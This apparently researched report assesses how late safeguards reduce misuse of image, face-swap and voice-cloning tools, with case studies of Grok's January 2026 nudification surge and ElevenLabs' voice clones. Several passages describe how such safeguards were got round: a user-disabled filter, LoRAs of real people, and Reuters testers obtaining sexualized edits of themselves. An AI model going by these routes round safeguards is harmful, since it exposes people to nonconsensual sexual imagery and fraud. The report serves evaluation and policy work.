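# How well safeguards added after launch reduce misuse of voice-cloning, image and face-swap tools

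## What it means for a late safeguard to work

Generative AI tools make pictures, video or speech on request. Some put one person's face on another person's body, and others imitate a voice from a recording. People have used such tools to harm others since at least December 2017, when Reddit users made dozens of fake nude photographs of famous women with a face-swap model (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). A nonconsensual sexual deepfake is a synthetic sexual image or video of a real person who did not agree to it. Nudification is one type, in which a clothed photograph is altered to make the person appear nude or sexualized. People mostly misuse cloned voices to commit fraud by impersonation.

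A late safeguard is a protection added to a generative tool, or to a platform that hosts the tool or its output, after the public has begun using it. Toolmakers and hosting sites have often added such protections only once abuse was under way. Whether a safeguard works depends a good deal on what is counted. A company can truthfully report that abuse on its own tool fell by 80% even if total abuse hardly changed.

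### From tool to victim

Abusive images and voice clones are made and spread in a few steps. A developer trains a model, which is stored as a large file of numbers. Someone runs that model as a service, such as a website, phone app or chatbot. A user sends the service a request, usually text with a photograph of the victim or, for a cloned voice, a recording. The service returns an output, and the user shares it where other people will see or hear it, such as on a social network, in a forum or group chat, or over the phone. Harm can start before the user shares anything, since a threat to publish is enough for extortion.

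Ding and her co-authors sorted the technologies behind sexual deepfakes into 11 categories with five roles. Two of the roles are creating and distributing the deepfakes, and the other three support that work. Search engines, app stores, advertisements and online communities lead users to the tools, cloud companies and code hosts keep the tools online, and payment processors let the tools' operators earn money.

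Late safeguards act at different points. An access restriction acts before the request by limiting who may use a tool or feature, through payment, identity checks, regional blocks or proof that the owner of a voice consents to its copying. A classifier filter is a second model that checks the request or the output and blocks what it classifies as forbidden. Removal can mean that a site for sharing image models, such as Civitai, deletes a model, or that a social network deletes a picture. A watermark is a mark in the output, often invisible, that lets software later recognise the file as synthetic, but it does not stop anyone from making the file. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) accordingly puts watermarks in a layer of monitoring after deployment, where they can help detect misuse. It argues for combining several safeguards because one may work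 where another fails, but it also notes large gaps in the evidence on how well they work outside the laboratory.

As Ding and colleagues point out, several websites and apps can give access to the same model, so a restriction on one leaves the others open. Misuse can therefore be displaced from one product to another even within a single company.

### Hosted tools and downloadable models

How much a late safeguard can do depends heavily on who holds the model. The provider of a hosted tool, such as the image tool in xAI's chatbot Grok, runs it on its own servers and can change it for every user at once. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, released in 2022, as an example of what that control allows. OpenAI filtered prompts and finished images, required users to register, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the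 system as problems appeared. Researchers still got it to produce some sexual content, but Kamachee and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

Users of a downloadable model run it on their own machines. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, distinguish hosted from downloadable models by oversight, since the developer of a hosted model controls every use of it, while the developer of a downloadable one cannot see how it is used after the download. Stability AI released its downloadable image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a filter for sexual content, but the filter ran on the user's computer and the user could turn it off. A developer can put better protections into the next version, but anyone who has the old version can keep using it. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities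 to Anyone*, conclude that no single body can prevent or even monitor misuse after such a release.

People can also keep and develop their own copies of software or a model, called forks, independently of the original. Deleting forks from a hosting site may not remove every copy. For example, according to *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?* from the code-hosting site GitHub, when the owner of a private project removes someone's access, GitHub deletes that person's forks on its site, but copies on the person's own computer remain.

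A LoRA (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that adapts an image or video model to a particular person, style or kind of scene. The trick is arithmetical. A layer of the model holds a large table of numbers, W₀. Ordinary further training would alter the whole table. LoRA training leaves W₀ alone and learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. When the model runs, the software uses

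W₀ + α × B × A

where α sets how strongly the add-on acts. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With B at 1,000 by 8 and A at 8 by 1,000, the add-on holds 16,000. According to *LoRAShield* (2025), a typical LoRA takes up about 100 megabytes, against more than five gigabytes for many full image models, and a user can load several into one base model. People can also store and share a LoRA separately from the model it modifies, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) explains. Hawkins and colleagues found that a LoRA of a specific person can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes to make.

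Late safeguards need to address base models and add-ons, such as LoRAs, separately. If a host deletes every LoRA of real people, the base model is unchanged. LoRAs made for the previous version also remain after a developer cleans up the base model. Deleting a file from one host may not end public access to it. Cui and colleagues traced sexual models that had disappeared from their original host but remained available through other links.

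### Four measurements

When a company adds a filter and says it works, the claim could rest on any of four measurements, and one can improve while another gets worse.

The refusal rate is the easiest measure to collect. A tester sends a fixed list of forbidden requests and counts how many the tool turns down. The test is easy to repeat and shows whether the filter does anything at all. But testers choose the list, and real users try again. If a filter refuses 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes ten has a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure shows only that the refusal rate overstates protection, not by how much. The problem is worse for downloadable models, because the tester examines the original and the abuser uses a modified copy. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten families of downloadable video models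 and found no developer that reported testing its model after further training intended to enable misuse.

Another measure is the share of outputs that are abusive, which an evaluator estimates by sampling what the tool produces. This share also changes with the amount of ordinary use. Suppose a tool makes a million images a day and 2% are abusive, which is 20,000. If a year later it makes three million a day and 1% are abusive, the share has halved but the daily number of abusive images has risen to 30,000. If a paywall instead cut use from one million to 100,000 images a day and 5% were abusive, the share would more than double while the number fell by three quarters, to 5,000.

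The number of abusive outputs is closer to what matters to victims. The on-tool effect is the change in that number on the tool or site that added the safeguard, and most companies that publish anything could in principle publish it. The net effect is the change in misuse across all tools and sites after people who were blocked have gone elsewhere. No company can compute it from its own records.

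### Displacement and the net reduction

Criminologists have dealt with the same problem for decades. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for police, defines displacement as offenders responding to prevention by shifting to a different place, time, target, tactic or type of crime. With generative tools, the relevant shifts are mostly in place and tactic. A user refused by one website may try another or run a downloadable model at home. Here, displacement means misuse that continues on another tool or site after the first one blocks it.

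A simple formula shows how much this can matter. It is an illustration made up for the purpose, not an established measure. Let s be the tool's share of all misuse before the safeguard, e the fraction of the tool's misuse that the safeguard blocks, and d the fraction of the blocked misuse that succeeds elsewhere. Then

net reduction = s × e × (1 − d)

With invented values of s = 0.4, e = 0.8 and d = 0.75, the net reduction is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.08, or 8%. In terms of 1,000 abusive images:

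| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the tool with the safeguard | 400 | 80 | −80% |
| Everywhere else | 600 | 840 | +40% |
| All tools together | 1,000 | 920 | −8% |

Suppose a safeguard blocks 320 abusive images, but users make 240 of them elsewhere, so it prevents only 80. The company would be correct to report an 80% reduction in abuse on its own tool, even if abuse on a rival's tool rose by 40% as a result.

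The formula also gives bounds when d is unknown. If d lies between 0 and 1, the net reduction in this example is between 0 and 32%, and better internal data from the company will not narrow that range. A tool that accounts for 5% of all misuse cannot reduce the total by more than 5%, however good its filter, unless the safeguard also discourages people from abusing other tools.

That exception is real enough to have a name, diffusion of benefits, and it corresponds to a negative d. A worked example in Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, the chapter of Guerette's guide on measurement, has both. Crime in the area under treatment falls from 200 to 100, one neighbouring area rises from 100 to 150, and another falls from 75 to 50. The net reduction is 75 crimes, so d is 0.25. It is also possible for d to exceed 1, if publicity about a ban brings in more new abusers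 than the ban stopped. (The same guide's *Appendix C* uses "net effect" differently, for the change in the treated area relative to a control area, before any allowance for displacement.)

The evidence from ordinary crime on how large d is likely to be is more encouraging than most people expect. Guerette reports a review of 102 evaluations in which evaluators looked for displacement 572 times. They found it in 26% of those instances and found diffusion of benefits in 27%. The 26% is how often evaluators saw any displacement, not the fraction of crime that moved, so it cannot be used as an estimate of d. Guerette also warns that some displacement escapes detection, for instance when offenders go where the police have no data. He explains that displacement often fails to appear because many offenders are opportunists, who stop when the easy opportunity goes, and the rest prefer familiar places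 and methods.

It is unclear how far this carries over to the internet, because another website is a search away, while another street may be miles away and belong to someone else. Still, online groups do not always move to competitors. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) examined the harassment forum Kiwi Farms after internet providers blocked it in August 2022. Discussion moved quickly to the messaging app Telegram, then drifted back once the forum was reachable again, with no significant shift to its main rival.

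Kamachee and his co-authors argue that a new safeguard can reduce misuse even when capable models are already in circulation, because friction deters casual users, and a substantial fraction of those who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that one more safeguard changes nothing, which in the formula would mean that d is close to 1. They compare this to digital piracy, where one study they cite found that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, although determined users could still find the files. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of releasing downloadable AI, is more conditional. Safeguards that skilled users can remove may still deter opportunists, but they also hinder legitimate users, and either effect can outweigh the other. How quickly abusers find substitutes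 needs to be measured separately. A safeguard could therefore have a low d among schoolchildren and a high d among the people who run nudification sites, and an average would describe neither group well.

### Before and after

Most evidence on late safeguards compares a count from before the change with a count from after it. Such a comparison needs a baseline, and one number from the week before is a poor one. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, describe the standard remedy. The evaluator takes many readings before the change, fits the trend, and extends it forward as an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Their model is

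Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

where Y is the outcome, T is time, and X is 0 before the change and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ the existing trend, β₂ captures a sudden jump, and β₃ a change in the slope. Applied to 59 months of Italian hospital records, a version of the model without the slope term put the fall in acute heart attacks and similar events after the 2005 ban on smoking in public places at about 11%.

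Ignoring the existing trend in abuse can make a late safeguard look less or more effective than it is. If abuse had been growing by a fifth each month and was expected to rise from 1,000 images to 1,200, a count of 1,100 after the safeguard is about 8% lower than expected, even though it is higher than the month before. Overestimating the effect is probably the more common error. Companies tend to act at the height of a scandal, and if the craze then fades by itself, almost any measure will seem to have worked.

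The evaluator also has to count the same thing before and after the safeguard is added. "Sexualized" can include pictures of people in bikinis or only nudity, and a company that introduces a better detector along with its filter may find more abuse even if there is less of it. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that changes in recording that coincide with the intervention can bias the results, as can other events at about the same time, such as a new law. To guard against the effects of other events, they suggest using a control group that the intervention did not affect.

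When no single unaffected forum is similar enough to serve as a control, researchers can build one from several. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) does this with the synthetic control method, which combines unaffected forums so that together they track the affected forum before the event, then measures the gap between the two afterwards. Placebo tests repeat the calculation for each unaffected forum as if the event had affected it. If these gaps are equally large, the original gap may be noise. Repeating the analysis with an earlier start date checks whether people had already reacted in anticipation.

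A control can mislead badly if displaced users move into it. In the invented example above, misuse on other tools rose by 40%. An evaluator who used those tools as the control would assume that misuse on the safeguarded tool would also have risen by 40%, from 400 images to 560, and would credit the safeguard with preventing 480. The safeguard actually blocked 320, and the total across all tools fell by only 80. The policing guide recommends measuring the places where offenders might go separately from the control, and choosing a control that none of them could reach. Such a control is hard to find for a tool whose users can open any other tool in a browser.

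## Filters and a paywall on Grok's image tool, 2026

In January 2026 the social network X added a paywall, a filter and regional limits to its chatbot Grok within about a week, after users had turned it into a public nudification tool. Newspapers, campaign groups and later academics counted Grok's pictures before and after the changes, so there is more data on this case than on most safeguards added to a hosted tool after launch. However, each group counted something slightly different.

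Elon Musk's AI company xAI makes Grok and, at the time, owned X. X users could mention Grok's account in a public thread, and its reply, including any picture, appeared publicly in that thread. X also had a Grok tab for private conversations, and xAI ran a separate Grok app and website. The January changes mainly affected the public account.

### The surge and the changes that followed

In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content to Grok's website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. Over the following months more and more users asked Grok's public account to undress people in photographs. Fortune (2026) reported that in late December Grok apparently began granting a large number of requests to alter pictures other people had posted. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use rose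 sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), put the account's output at more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The daily average rose about fourteenfold, from about 35,000 images to nearly half a million.

Putting Grok's image tool inside X removed most of the work of making and posting a sexual deepfake. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, describes four steps this used to take: getting a capable tool, finding a photograph of the target, generating the picture in private, and posting it publicly. On X, a user could do all four with one reply that mentioned Grok. AI Forensics found that 95% of mentions of the Grok account were replies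 to other people's posts, so the altered picture often appeared in the thread under the victim's own post.

Musk first responded on 3 January by warning that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. On 8 January (9 January in some accounts), X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Scottish politics magazine Holyrood noted that this applied to paying users too. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, X also promised further limits in places "where such content is illegal", without naming them.

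Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access to Grok on 12 January, and the Philippines also imposed a block. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted theirs after X's announcement. Nobody has published a measurement of how the national blocks or X's regional limits affected the number of abusive images, so the evidence below concerns the paywall and the filter.

### How many images Grok made

For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyze 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. They used one to find images containing women and the other to classify whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the account's 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women, and called this estimate conservative.

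The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that researches online abuse, reached a higher estimate over a slightly longer period. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualized. That share of the 4.6 million images the group attributed to Grok over those 11 days is about 3 million, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

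In a random sample that large, the margin of error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The group's estimate for children is less precise. It found 101 sexualized images of children in the sample and scaled them up to about 23,000, but sampling error means the total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. However, 23,000 is the middle of the range rather than the minimum, and calling the images child sexual abuse assumes that every image the group called sexualized meets the legal definition.

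The Center's definition matters more here than sampling error. It counted anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini meets this definition. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not examine the original photographs or the prompts and did not try to establish consent.

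AI Forensics collected 20,000 images between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering for content, and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% were women. Multiplying the two gives about 43%, close to the New York Times figure of 41% for sexualized women, though the two periods barely overlap. The headline totals of 1.8 million and 3 million therefore probably conflict less than they seem to. Most of the gap comes from whether men and children are counted, and some from the extra days.

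All three groups counted images that look sexualized, which is a wider class than nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, but the number would still be enormous if a large share were excluded. Conger and colleagues cite academic research on one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and single pictures are not equivalent, but Grok's public account probably produced a large part of all the sexual deepfakes posted publicly during those nine days. In the formula for net reduction, s was therefore high, so a safeguard on this one account could in principle have a large effect.

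### The fall in mid-January

AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from 53% to below 10%. This is the closest thing to a clean before-and-after comparison in the episode, because the same group measured the same thing on the same account both times.

The block on editing real people may not explain the fall, because X announced it on 14 January, after the second measurement or at about the same time. NBC News had already reviewed the public account's replies on the morning of 9 January, hours after the paywall went up, and found that the account appeared to have largely stopped producing sexualized images of identifiable people.

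AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of Grok's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody new had subscribed, the number of images made with Grok would have fallen by 78%. New York Times reporters observed that the limit significantly reduced the number of images, but they gave no figure.

A paywall explains a fall in the number of images much more easily than a fall in the share that are sexualized. If the change in users alone had caused the fall in share, fewer than 10% of verified users' images would already have shown people in minimal attire in December, compared with at least 65% of everyone else's (0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65% ≈ 53%). Paying users may well have made such images less often, but a gap that wide is hard to believe. xAI more likely tightened its filters around the time of the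 paywall and announced the policy later. AI Forensics also took the fall as a sign that X had put some safeguards in place.

Other factors may also have affected the counts in the same fortnight. French authorities had opened an investigation on 2 January, the press was covering little else about Grok, and trends on social networks fade quickly anyway. None of the groups had a control that would separate these effects from those of the safeguards. The baseline is also short, since Grok had been editing other people's photographs on this scale for only a few days before the counting started.

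The paywall also drew criticism from AI Forensics, which complained that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents by a researcher named Lefkowitz, who made much the same argument. The criticism is fair as far as intent goes, since a subscriber could keep requesting the same pictures until the filter stopped them. But a charge does put off people who were only joining in with a craze, and a subscription probably makes an abuser easier to identify. The paywall is a weak safeguard against a determined user, for whom the price is small.

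### The app and the website

The paywall and the filter mostly did not apply outside Grok's public account. On the morning that account went quiet, NBC News found that the Grok tab on X and the standalone app still complied with requests to put people into swimsuits and underwear without their consent. Neither required payment. Almost two weeks later, Conger and colleagues reported that the restrictions still did not cover the app or the website.

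In a more systematic test by Reuters, nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented a scenario for each request, usually one in which the person pictured had not agreed to the altered image.

- From 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of the 45 cases the reporters had told it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that they would use the pictures to degrade the person.
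- On 27 and 28 January it did so for 29 of 43 prompts.

The reporters' success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. With so few prompts, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. Even 67% is far too high to count as protection. The reporters received a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven cases. The other failures were errors, no response or pictures of somebody else.

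The reporters also ran identical or nearly identical prompts through OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one. Filters that catch blunt requests of this kind were therefore feasible, and xAI's rivals were already using them on products with very large numbers of users. Reuters did not test whether those filters would hold up against people trying to get round them.

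Grok's own app and website matter more for displacement than rival tools do. Someone shut out of the public account in mid-January could open another Grok product instead of learning to run a downloadable model at home, and could use the Grok tab without leaving X. AI Forensics, citing its work with the magazine Wired, described the website's output as far more explicit than anything the public account had posted, with full nudity and sexual acts. The group also looked at two thousand user conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity. It did not explain in its brief how it chose those conversations, so the proportion can't be generalized to all Grok users.

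Nobody has counted how many people made the move. xAI could count them from its own logs, at least those who used the same account on both products. The company answered Reuters' questions with a stock reply accusing the press of lying, and did not respond to the New York Times.

The strongest argument for the January changes is probably that moving the abuse from a public thread to a private app changes the harm, even if the amount of abuse does not fall. To make the picture public, the person has to save it and post it somewhere, which is one of the steps Grok's public account had removed, and some people will not bother. A picture that never leaves a stranger's phone still violates the victim, but in a different way from one that appears under her own post, where her colleagues can see it.

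### February and March

The best evidence on what happened next comes from Fontana and colleagues at Delft. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they used ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times every day, collecting the twenty or so most recent conversations on each visit. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the about 2 million conversations they collected, and the images in 50,041 of those were still retrievable.

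They then looked for conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok supplied it. An AI model that reads both text and images flagged 2,643. A human annotator reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%. Sexualized edits appeared throughout the five weeks, usually in a few per cent of each day's image conversations and in slightly more than 6% on one day.

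Human review removed 42% of what the model had flagged, lowering the headline figure from 5.3% to 3.05%. The January estimates relied much more heavily on automated classification, so they may be too high.

The 3.05% could be somewhat too low. The team checked for missed cases in a hundred conversations that the model had cleared, and a miss rate of one in a hundred would mean around 470 missed cases in the whole set. In 1,436 conversations, the images were gone because users had deleted them or X had taken them down. Abusive images were presumably the most likely to disappear. Even if all 1,436 conversations had been abusive, the share of cases would still have been below 6%.

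The confirmed cases also give some idea of what the filter was catching. Requests to put someone in swimwear, which were popular in January and were the example X gave when it announced its block, made up only 5.2% of them. Changes to a sexualized outfit, including bikinis, appeared in 54.1%, and requests to remove clothing or increase nudity in 42.2% (one conversation can fall under several categories). In late January, Conger and colleagues had already noticed that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. This pattern fits a filter that blocked the kind of abuse that had made the news better than other kinds. But users may instead have changed what they asked for, which cannot be checked without a record of refused requests.

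Abuse was concentrated among a few users. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, about 4.2% of those who had asked for an image. The 170 people responsible for more than one case accounted for 56.2% of the total, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3%, or roughly 34 cases each. If anything, these figures understate the concentration, because the team saw only a sample of Grok's conversations and a habitual abuser may appear in it only once.

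If X had suspended each of the 839 users immediately after their first confirmed case, 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%) would not have happened, even with no change to the filter. This is an upper limit for the sample, because it assumes perfect detection and that nobody returns under a new name. But it suggests that enforcement against accounts could prevent much of the misuse that X was relying on the filter to stop, a possibility X's announcements did not address.

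xAI has pursued some individuals. In July it sued a Grok user in South Carolina, accusing him of making child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*, reports that a court filing by xAI credits the company with helping to get at least 244 users arrested over child sexual abuse material. The lawsuit describes Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control", which places the blame entirely on users. Arrests for abuse images of children say little about how X treats someone who sexualizes photographs of an adult.

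### Why the percentages do not form a series

Set side by side, the figures seem to show abuse falling from 53% or 65% to 3%:

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 Dec – 1 Jan | People in minimal attire | 20,000 images | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec – 8 Jan | Sexualized men, women or children | 20,000 images | 65% |
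| Conger and colleagues | 1 – 7 Jan | Sexualized women | 525,000 images | at least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13 – 14 Jan | People in minimal attire | Images (number not given) | under 10% |
| Reuters | 14 – 16 Jan | Sexualized pictures of the reporters | 55 test prompts | 82% |
| Reuters | 27 – 28 Jan | Sexualized pictures of the reporters | 43 test prompts | 67% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb – 27 March | Sexualized edits of real people, requested and delivered | 50,041 conversations | 3.05% |

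The 53% and 3% figures count different things, so they don't show a fall of 50 percentage points. December's 53% includes any person in minimal attire, even an AI-generated woman on a beach who resembles no real person, or a swimmer who was already in a photograph before Grok changed the background. The Delft team would have excluded both, so its method would have given a December figure below 53%, though nobody knows by how much. The units also differ, because one conversation can contain several images.

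The percentages also don't measure the number of images. AI Forensics found that the share fell from 53% to just under 10%. If Grok had kept posting at its peak rate of 4.4 million images in nine days, nearly 10% would be about 440,000. In the nine days before the surge, Grok posted 311,762 images, and 53% of those would be about 165,000. The number of such images would therefore have more than doubled while their share fell by four fifths. Volume did fall from its peak, but nobody has published by how much. The Delft team sampled the replies page and could not say how many images Grok made in total, so their 1,526 cases, about 41 a day, are a minimum.

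The table also omits requests that Grok refused, except in the Reuters rows, because a refused request produces no image. A filter that blocked nine in ten abusive requests could therefore produce the same 3% share as one that blocked none, if more people were making such requests.

The table is good evidence only that the public flood of pictures of people wearing very little stopped. Such pictures made up roughly half of those Grok posted publicly in late December, but no longer did by mid-January. On the account X had tried hardest to fix, abuse continued at a lower level for at least ten weeks after X announced its block.

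### After March

The evidence after 27 March is thinner, consisting only of searches by journalists and a remark by one regulator. In April an NBC News review found dozens of sexualized images of real people that users had shared on X over the previous month, according to the news site NewsX. In June Wired found dozens of sexualized images and videos on Grok's image service, many of famous women and at least one of a member of the US Congress. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the findings, adds that some of the material became unavailable after Wired asked about it and that X removed several posts for breaking its rules.

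Searches like these prove that abuse continued but not whether it was rising or falling, because a reporter looking for examples will stop after finding enough for a story. Dozens of images in a month is fewer than the Delft team found, but that team examined 50,000 conversations.

Canada's privacy commissioner, who had opened a formal investigation, also published preliminary findings in June. The commissioner said that xAI might have broken federal privacy law by not building in proper protections from the start. Five months after X introduced the new limits, the commissioner had not yet seen evidence that they worked.

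### What regulators have done

Regulators influenced X before any of them had reached a decision. The trade site Social Media Today attributes the January changes to the threat of regional bans. That explanation fits the timing of the editing block, which X announced two days after Malaysia and Indonesia cut off access to Grok and Britain opened an investigation. It fits the paywall less well, since the paywall came before those actions, though by then French authorities were investigating and the European Commission had ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok.

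The formal cases have moved slowly. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which lets it fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. On 3 February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act's coverage of a chatbot depends on whether the service lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography. Ofcom then ran a behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X during February and March, using accounts and devices that its researchers controlled. The audit covers almost the same weeks as the Delft study and might have been a useful check on it.

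Ofcom had published no figures from the audit by 14 October, when it last updated its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, setting aside those on protecting children from pornography after X fixed an age-check fault that had little to do with Grok. The investigation remained open, with no provisional finding against X, and Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

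The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle described the case as a test of whether the law works at all. X has published three annual risk reports under the Act, and she found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk. She thinks Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to it that X had to include it. If the Commission agrees, X would have had a legal duty to look for this kind of abuse before it happened, and the safeguards of January 2026 would have come too late to meet that duty.

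The unprotected parts of Grok also fall outside the Digital Services Act. AI Forensics pointed out in January that the act did not cover Grok's website and mobile apps, and warned that X could satisfy regulators while the same capabilities stayed available there. That fairly describes what X and xAI did, though they may equally have fixed the public account first because everyone could see the pictures there. An EU ban on AI nudification tools, which took effect in the first week of December, applies to AI systems themselves and may close some of the gap. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions will achieve much if the Commission does not enforce the existing ones.

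In the United States, the action has come from state attorneys general. Thirty-five wrote to xAI in January to ask how it would prevent such images, and California's ordered the company on 16 January to stop generating them. In November two more, both Democrats, sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images. The suits allege that xAI built the "spicy mode" to produce nudity, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for pending legal claims, including some over Grok.

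## Consent checks and blocked voices on voice-cloning services

Most of the evidence on voice safeguards comes from testers who try to clone a voice without permission and note whether the service lets them. This gives a refusal rate but doesn't measure fraud. Cloned voices usually reach victims in private phone calls, which often leave nothing for researchers to count, whereas Grok posted its pictures in public threads, where outsiders could collect and count them.

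ElevenLabs, a start-up whose software reads text aloud in a voice the user chooses, is the best-documented case. Misuse of its tool caused two scandals a year apart, and the company announced new protections after each.

### Payment, detection and tracing

ElevenLabs developed its technology to dub films, audiobooks and games into other languages in the original speaker's voice, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023). At first anyone could clone a voice for free and anonymously. In late January 2023 people began sharing fake clips in which Hillary Clinton read out a transphobic text, Bill Gates said that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS, and the actress Emma Watson read from *Mein Kampf*. Gizmodo found similar clips on the forum 4chan in the voices of anime and video game characters. On 30 January the company acknowledged a "crazy weekend" and a growing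 number of misuse cases.

ElevenLabs acted within days. By 1 February, it had stopped free users from making custom voices, promised a tool for detecting its own audio, and said it would ban abusive accounts, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). TweakTown reported that the company also said it had always been able to trace clips made with its software.

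Requiring payment helps mainly by identifying users. A card links the account to someone whom a bank has presumably checked, and it makes opening a new account after a ban more inconvenient. According to ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections*, contact and payment details also help the company block accounts at sign-up if they are linked to fraud or to places it considers high-risk. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* put the price at $5 in 2025 and considered it a weak barrier. The price itself deters hardly anyone, probably only casual users, as with Grok's paywall.

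The detector, which ElevenLabs calls its AI Speech Classifier, estimates whether a recording came from ElevenLabs, and anyone can use it free. A positive result is useful to a journalist or an election official, but a negative one does not show that a voice is real, because the clip may come from another company's model. ElevenLabs also keeps enough information about what each account generates to trace a clip to the customer who made it.

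Both work only if someone has the recording, and both act after the harm is done. A family that receives one fraudulent call will seldom have recorded it.

The second scandal tested these measures in January 2024, when thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, according to Michigan Public (2024). The voice told Democrats to save their votes for November. Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, identified ElevenLabs' software as the source, and ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee for the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, Brookman (2025) attributes the clone to a political consultant and a magician.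 The consultant later faced a $6 million fine and criminal charges.

By then ElevenLabs had required payment for cloning for almost a year, so the requirement did not prevent the call. It may have made the account easier to find, though the company has not said how it did so. The call was also unusually easy to trace because thousands of people had received the same message, the press was interested, and a specialist firm analysed the audio. Few of these conditions apply to a call asking one grandmother for bail money.

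### Blocking the voices of politicians

Before the robocall, ElevenLabs let customers clone politicians as long as listeners could tell the result was parody. Afterwards it introduced "no-go voices", a list of people whose voices its software should refuse to clone. The list first covered presidential and prime ministerial candidates in the United States and Britain.

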